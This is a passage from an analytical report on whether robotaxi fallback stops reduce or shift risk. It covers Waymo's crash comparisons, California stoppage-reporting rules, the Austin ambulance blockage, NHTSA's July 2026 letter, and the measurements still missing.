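| Everyone | 9 | 5.5 | 2.5 | +1 |

A stop can reduce the total risk while moving some of it to other people. Here, it reduces the total by 1 unit but raises the risk to the people behind the car and those waiting elsewhere by 6.5 units.

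If the car is empty, the first row no longer applies, and the same stop has a balance of −1.5. Robotaxis often drive without passengers. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them. For the other 47% of the distance, a fallback could benefit only people outside the car.

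A designer can improve the balance by removing false alarms, even if the stop is no safer. The example had 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. If remote agents dismissed 80% of the false alarms before the car stopped, and never dismissed a real one, about a third of the remaining alarms would be real. Each stop would then avoid 33 units of harm on average, and a lane stop could last more than half an hour before its crash risk outweighed the benefit.

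The balance also depends on what the stop is compared with. A 15-minute lane stop is worse than carrying on, but a 15-minute stop on the shoulder subtracts only 3.75 units, leaving a balance of +5.25 before delays. An operator that compares its lane stops only with carrying on can miss that a better stop was available.

Adding everything up lets a gain for one person cancel a loss for another, which not everyone will accept. The passengers chose to ride in the car, but the driver behind had no say. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a separate limit on how often each class of harm may occur. Under such a norm, fewer minor injuries could not make up for too many severe ones. An assessor could extend this by also setting a limit for each group of people in the table.

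A car can also take the driver behind into account while it is still moving. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, simulated a car that might hit a jaywalking pedestrian if it brakes too little, or cause a rear-end collision if it brakes too hard. Their framework adapts the car's driving to limits set for several levels of injury.

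### What the crash comparisons cover

The main public evidence that driverless cars reduce risk is a comparison of crash rates. Waymo compares its record with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. It claims that through the end of 2025 its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 83% fewer that triggered airbags and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

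Waymo makes this comparison itself, and the figure for human drivers is an estimate because many minor crashes never reach the police. Understanding AI reviewed the 78 serious crashes the company reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. This is consistent with the company's claims but doesn't test the size of the claimed reduction.

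Even if the percentages are right, they cover all of Waymo's driving and don't isolate what happens when a car asks for help or stops. They also count only collisions, so they leave out harms such as an ambulance arriving four minutes late. A crash between two other vehicles trying to get around a stopped robotaxi may not appear in the robotaxi's record either.

Assigning fault can also mislead. When a driver runs into a robotaxi standing in a lane, the collision should count against the stop, even though the driver is usually to blame. The collision might not have happened if the robotaxi had pulled over.

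The crash record gives some idea of how much harm the stops would have to do to cancel the benefit of fewer crashes. Suppose an injury crash counts as 1,000 units of harm and an average obstruction as 10. Each avoided crash then offsets 100 obstructions, and the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout would cancel about 16 avoided crashes. With these invented weights, a fleet could cause a lot of obstruction and still do more good than harm.

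Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wants Waymo's cars out of service until the company proves that they can deal with emergency vehicles, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*. If Waymo's estimates are sound, withdrawing the cars would also give up the reduction in crashes. But a good crash record doesn't justify keeping a poor fallback, because a fleet that pulled over sooner could keep the reduction and block fewer ambulances.

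### Other drivers hitting stationary cars

Nobody appears to have published a count of automated vehicles that other drivers hit during a fallback stop. The closest figure comes from an *Accident Analysis & Prevention* study that the California State Assembly cites. The study found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Its title refers to crashes at intersections, so the share may not apply to all roads.

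That figure does not separate robotaxis that stopped for no good reason from those waiting at a red light, and it also includes cars that were still moving. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard and caused rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Hard braking and standing still both endanger the driver behind, but they need different remedies.

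An analyst can use the speed recorded in federal crash reports to find stationary vehicles, but not to tell why they had stopped. One report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a crash in Lennox, California, in February 2026. A Waymo car had stopped to let another driver reverse out of a driveway, and the other car backed into it. The Waymo's speed is recorded as 0 mph, as it would be for a robotaxi stranded on a motorway. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to read each report's description, which may not give the reason for the stop.

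Adding fields for the reason for each stop and its length would solve most of this problem. An analyst could then calculate r in the account, the number of collisions per hour that vehicles spend stopped in a lane. The videos from Wuhan show that such collisions happen, but not how often.

### Two official ways to count stops

For years, California had little information about stops without a collision. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned of immobilised cars only from social media and news reports. The state's other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), required companies in its main programme to count collisions and complaints, but noted that neither of its programmes required detailed information about stoppages. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* added that requirement.

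The two regulators now count different events. The CPUC's *stoppage event* is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, including an answer from a remote agent. The DMV's *vehicle immobilization* has no minimum length, but it counts only if the car is in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely.

The long stops during the San Francisco blackout were all stoppage events, but at most the 60 or so in which people had to retrieve the car would clearly have been immobilizations. The distinction is slightly unclear because the DMV's form also lists a remote assistant's command as a way to remove a car. A 90-second stop that blocks an ambulance may appear in neither count if the car then continues on its own.

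Still, the DMV's new reports cover much of what the account needs. For each immobilization, the California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* asks for:

- the time, the coordinates and the speed limit of the road
- how many minutes the car stood there before a person drove it
- what the company tried first, and how the car was finally moved
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an active emergency, or stood on rail tracks
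- whether several of the company's cars blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other.

Companies must also report their mileage, so the DMV can calculate a rate per mile. The form has no separate field for why the car stopped or how long it delayed anyone else, though a company could include both in the written description. Without the reason, an outsider can estimate the disruption the stops caused but not what they prevented.

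The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports from companies with a permit for commercial service. The DMV does not appear to have published any figures from those reports yet. Manufacturers of privately owned cars also have to report immobilizations, but they can leave out the time and place.

Hard braking has weaker coverage because only companies with testing permits have to report it, so the rule does not apply to ordinary commercial service. An event counts if the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² during a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM), the normal limit in UN Regulation 157, would not meet this threshold.

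Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a third-party tally of Waymo's filings, gives 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 completed trips for the last quarter of 2025. Neither rate shows how many of the collisions or complaints involved a fallback.

### The ambulance in Austin

After the mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, witnesses filmed a Waymo car, on its way to pick up a passenger, standing sideways across a street in front of an ambulance. Waymo said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting* that the car had detected a blocked road and begun a U-turn. It said the car "briefly yielded" when the ambulance appeared mid-turn, and that an officer helped. The video shows the car repeatedly moving and stopping.

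Accounts of the delay differ. The man who had ordered the car said it blocked emergency vehicles for a couple of minutes, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that police told a city council committee that moving the car took a few minutes. The earlier figure of nearly a minute covers only the time the officer needed to disengage the system and drive the car away.

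Robert Luckritz, the head of the local ambulance service, did not believe the delay had affected any patient. He said responders reached the scene within 57 seconds and more than 20 units responded. The victims therefore did not depend on the blocked ambulance alone. This is good evidence that the delay did no harm in this shooting, but poor evidence that a similar delay would be harmless in another emergency. If a single ambulance is on its way to a cardiac arrest, the patient bears the whole delay. John Nohinek, a lawyer who follows such cases, made a similar point in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* when he called the city "very lucky".

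It is also unclear whether the Austin stop was a fallback at all. *When Stopping Fails* treats it as one, but on Waymo's account the car was giving way to the ambulance, as the law requires, and did so in a position that blocked the road. The distinction hardly matters to the ambulance crew, but it matters to engineers because a better minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) would not correct a car that yields in the wrong place.

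Waymo gave officials a confidential account of the event and promised to improve its emergency procedures, but did not send anyone to the council committee's meeting. Responders at the meeting also said that automated cars had ignored officers directing traffic and driven through flooded roads and barriers at railway crossings. Those cars should have stopped and didn't, so a rule that made cars stop less often would make these cases worse.

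### A collection of eleven incidents

*When Stopping Fails* includes the Austin case in a table of eleven entries from 2022 to 2026. In about seven of them, a vehicle caused harm by standing or stopping in the wrong place. During bad weather in Austin, for example, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped together in traffic lanes and cut off access to narrow streets. The weather case closely matches the pattern in the risk account, because stopping protected the cars from the storm but left other drivers with a partly blocked road.

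The paper also describes how stationary cars limited how far ahead human drivers could see, which gave them less time to notice hazards. This harm would not be included in a count of delays.

The other four entries are different. One car drove at night without headlights, some drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines, and another drove away from police officers. The fourth entry is the Cruise crash, in which the car stopped and then did further harm by moving again.

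Some entries cover a single event and others a pattern of repeated stops, so the table can't be used to calculate a rate. According to the paper, its sample is small, and companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. The table is useful evidence of how a stop can transfer harm to other people, but not of how much harm is transferred or how often.

### The regulator's letter of July 2026

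According to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, still counted long stops in traffic lanes among the odd but annoying things automated vehicles did in March 2026. His tone was different, at least about emergencies, in a letter to developers of driverless systems on 8 July, which described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous several months (NHTSA, 2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

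Morrison called a vehicle that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public". He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which in safety engineering means that the design is inadequate even though no part has broken. A company therefore can't answer the letter by showing that its cars worked as intended.

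The letter followed a closed-door meeting between the agency and emergency services, according to *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* (Chemello, 2026). A month earlier, a Dallas television station had published body-camera video of another case. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo car that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion.

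NHTSA's letter gave no incident count or mileage, so it does not show whether the problem was getting worse or only growing with the fleets. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, points out that the letter also named no company and specified no penalties. NHTSA promised to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

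NHTSA does not appear to have published what the companies proposed. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the release that accompanied the letter, said the agency had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017 and had started work on performance standards. Either could eventually set a limit on obstruction.

California's rules already go further, because a company whose cars violate an official order to clear an area can face permit restrictions or suspension, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Such an order can keep more cars from arriving, but it does less about a car that is already stuck. In Austin, first responders were on the scene before anyone was likely to have marked the area to be cleared on a map.

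### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Operators can correctly reply that human drivers also crash and get in the way of ambulances. Some people who watched the Austin video online blamed the drivers in the next lane for rolling forward and leaving no room. Human drivers also committed most of the city's school bus violations.

The comparison needs a rate, though, and nobody seems to have measured one for obstruction. In an invented example, a city has 400,000 human-driven cars and 800 robotaxis, and in one year human drivers block emergency vehicles 2,000 times and robotaxis 20 times. Human drivers cause 99% of the cases, but the average robotaxi causes five times as many as the average human-driven car. If robotaxis also drive five times as far per vehicle, the two rates per mile are equal.

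How long each case lasts can change the result again. If a human driver typically moves within 10 seconds and a robotaxi within three minutes, the robotaxis cause 18 times as much delay per mile. An officer can shout at a driver to pull forward, but may have to contact a company to get a driverless car moved. The operators' reply is therefore much stronger on crashes, for which they have published comparisons, than on obstruction.

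Human drivers rarely all stop at once for the same reason. A thousand one-minute delays spread over a year would cause less harm than the same delays on one evening, when a city may have no clear route left.

Automated fleets do have an advantage over human drivers, because a company can correct every car with one update, while a city can't retrain all its drivers. That advantage depends on the correction working, and Waymo's freeway and school bus recalls are a reason not to assume that it will.

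The law also treats human drivers and driverless cars differently. Human drivers who impede responders can face fines or jail, according to NHTSA's letter. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, California now lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices could become a useful record of obstruction because an officer at the scene writes them rather than the company.

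### Measurements that would decide the matter

Most of the missing evidence already exists in some form, but different organisations hold it:

| What the account needs | How to measure it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided (q and H) | Replay recorded stops in simulation and let the car continue | Operators |
| Frequency | All stops per million miles, including short ones | Operators, with partial reports to California |
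| Danger of the position (M and r) | Collisions during the manoeuvre and per hour of standing, by type of road | Operators and NHTSA |
| Resolution time (t) | The full range of times, including the longest | Operators, with partial reports to California |
| Delay to others (d) | Match vehicle logs with ambulance, fire and bus records | Operators and cities, separately |
| The human comparison | Count blockages by all vehicles from cameras on emergency vehicles | Nobody, as far as is known |

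The harm avoided is the hardest to measure, because a successful stop leaves no crash to record. A simulation can estimate what would have happened if the car had continued, but the estimate depends on how the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave. An independent laboratory should therefore run the simulations for a sample of stops that the operator did not choose.

A lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence that stopping is safe, even over thousands of stops. If an operator records 3,000 stops and no serious injury, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit of 3/3,000, or one serious injury per 1,000 stops, with 95% confidence. If a serious injury counts as 10,000 units of harm, the true harm could still be as high as 10 units per stop, which is more than the 9 units that each alarm avoids in the example. To rule this out, the operator would need to record far more stops or count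 near misses as well.

Minutes of blocked road are much easier to compare than injuries. An operator could randomly assign half its cars to wait in the lane for an agent's answer and the other half to pull over first wherever the kerb is clear. After a few thousand requests, it would know how much lane-blocking time pulling over first saves and how many extra risky manoeuvres it causes. If the city matched the results with its dispatch records, it could also see whether fewer ambulances and buses lost time.
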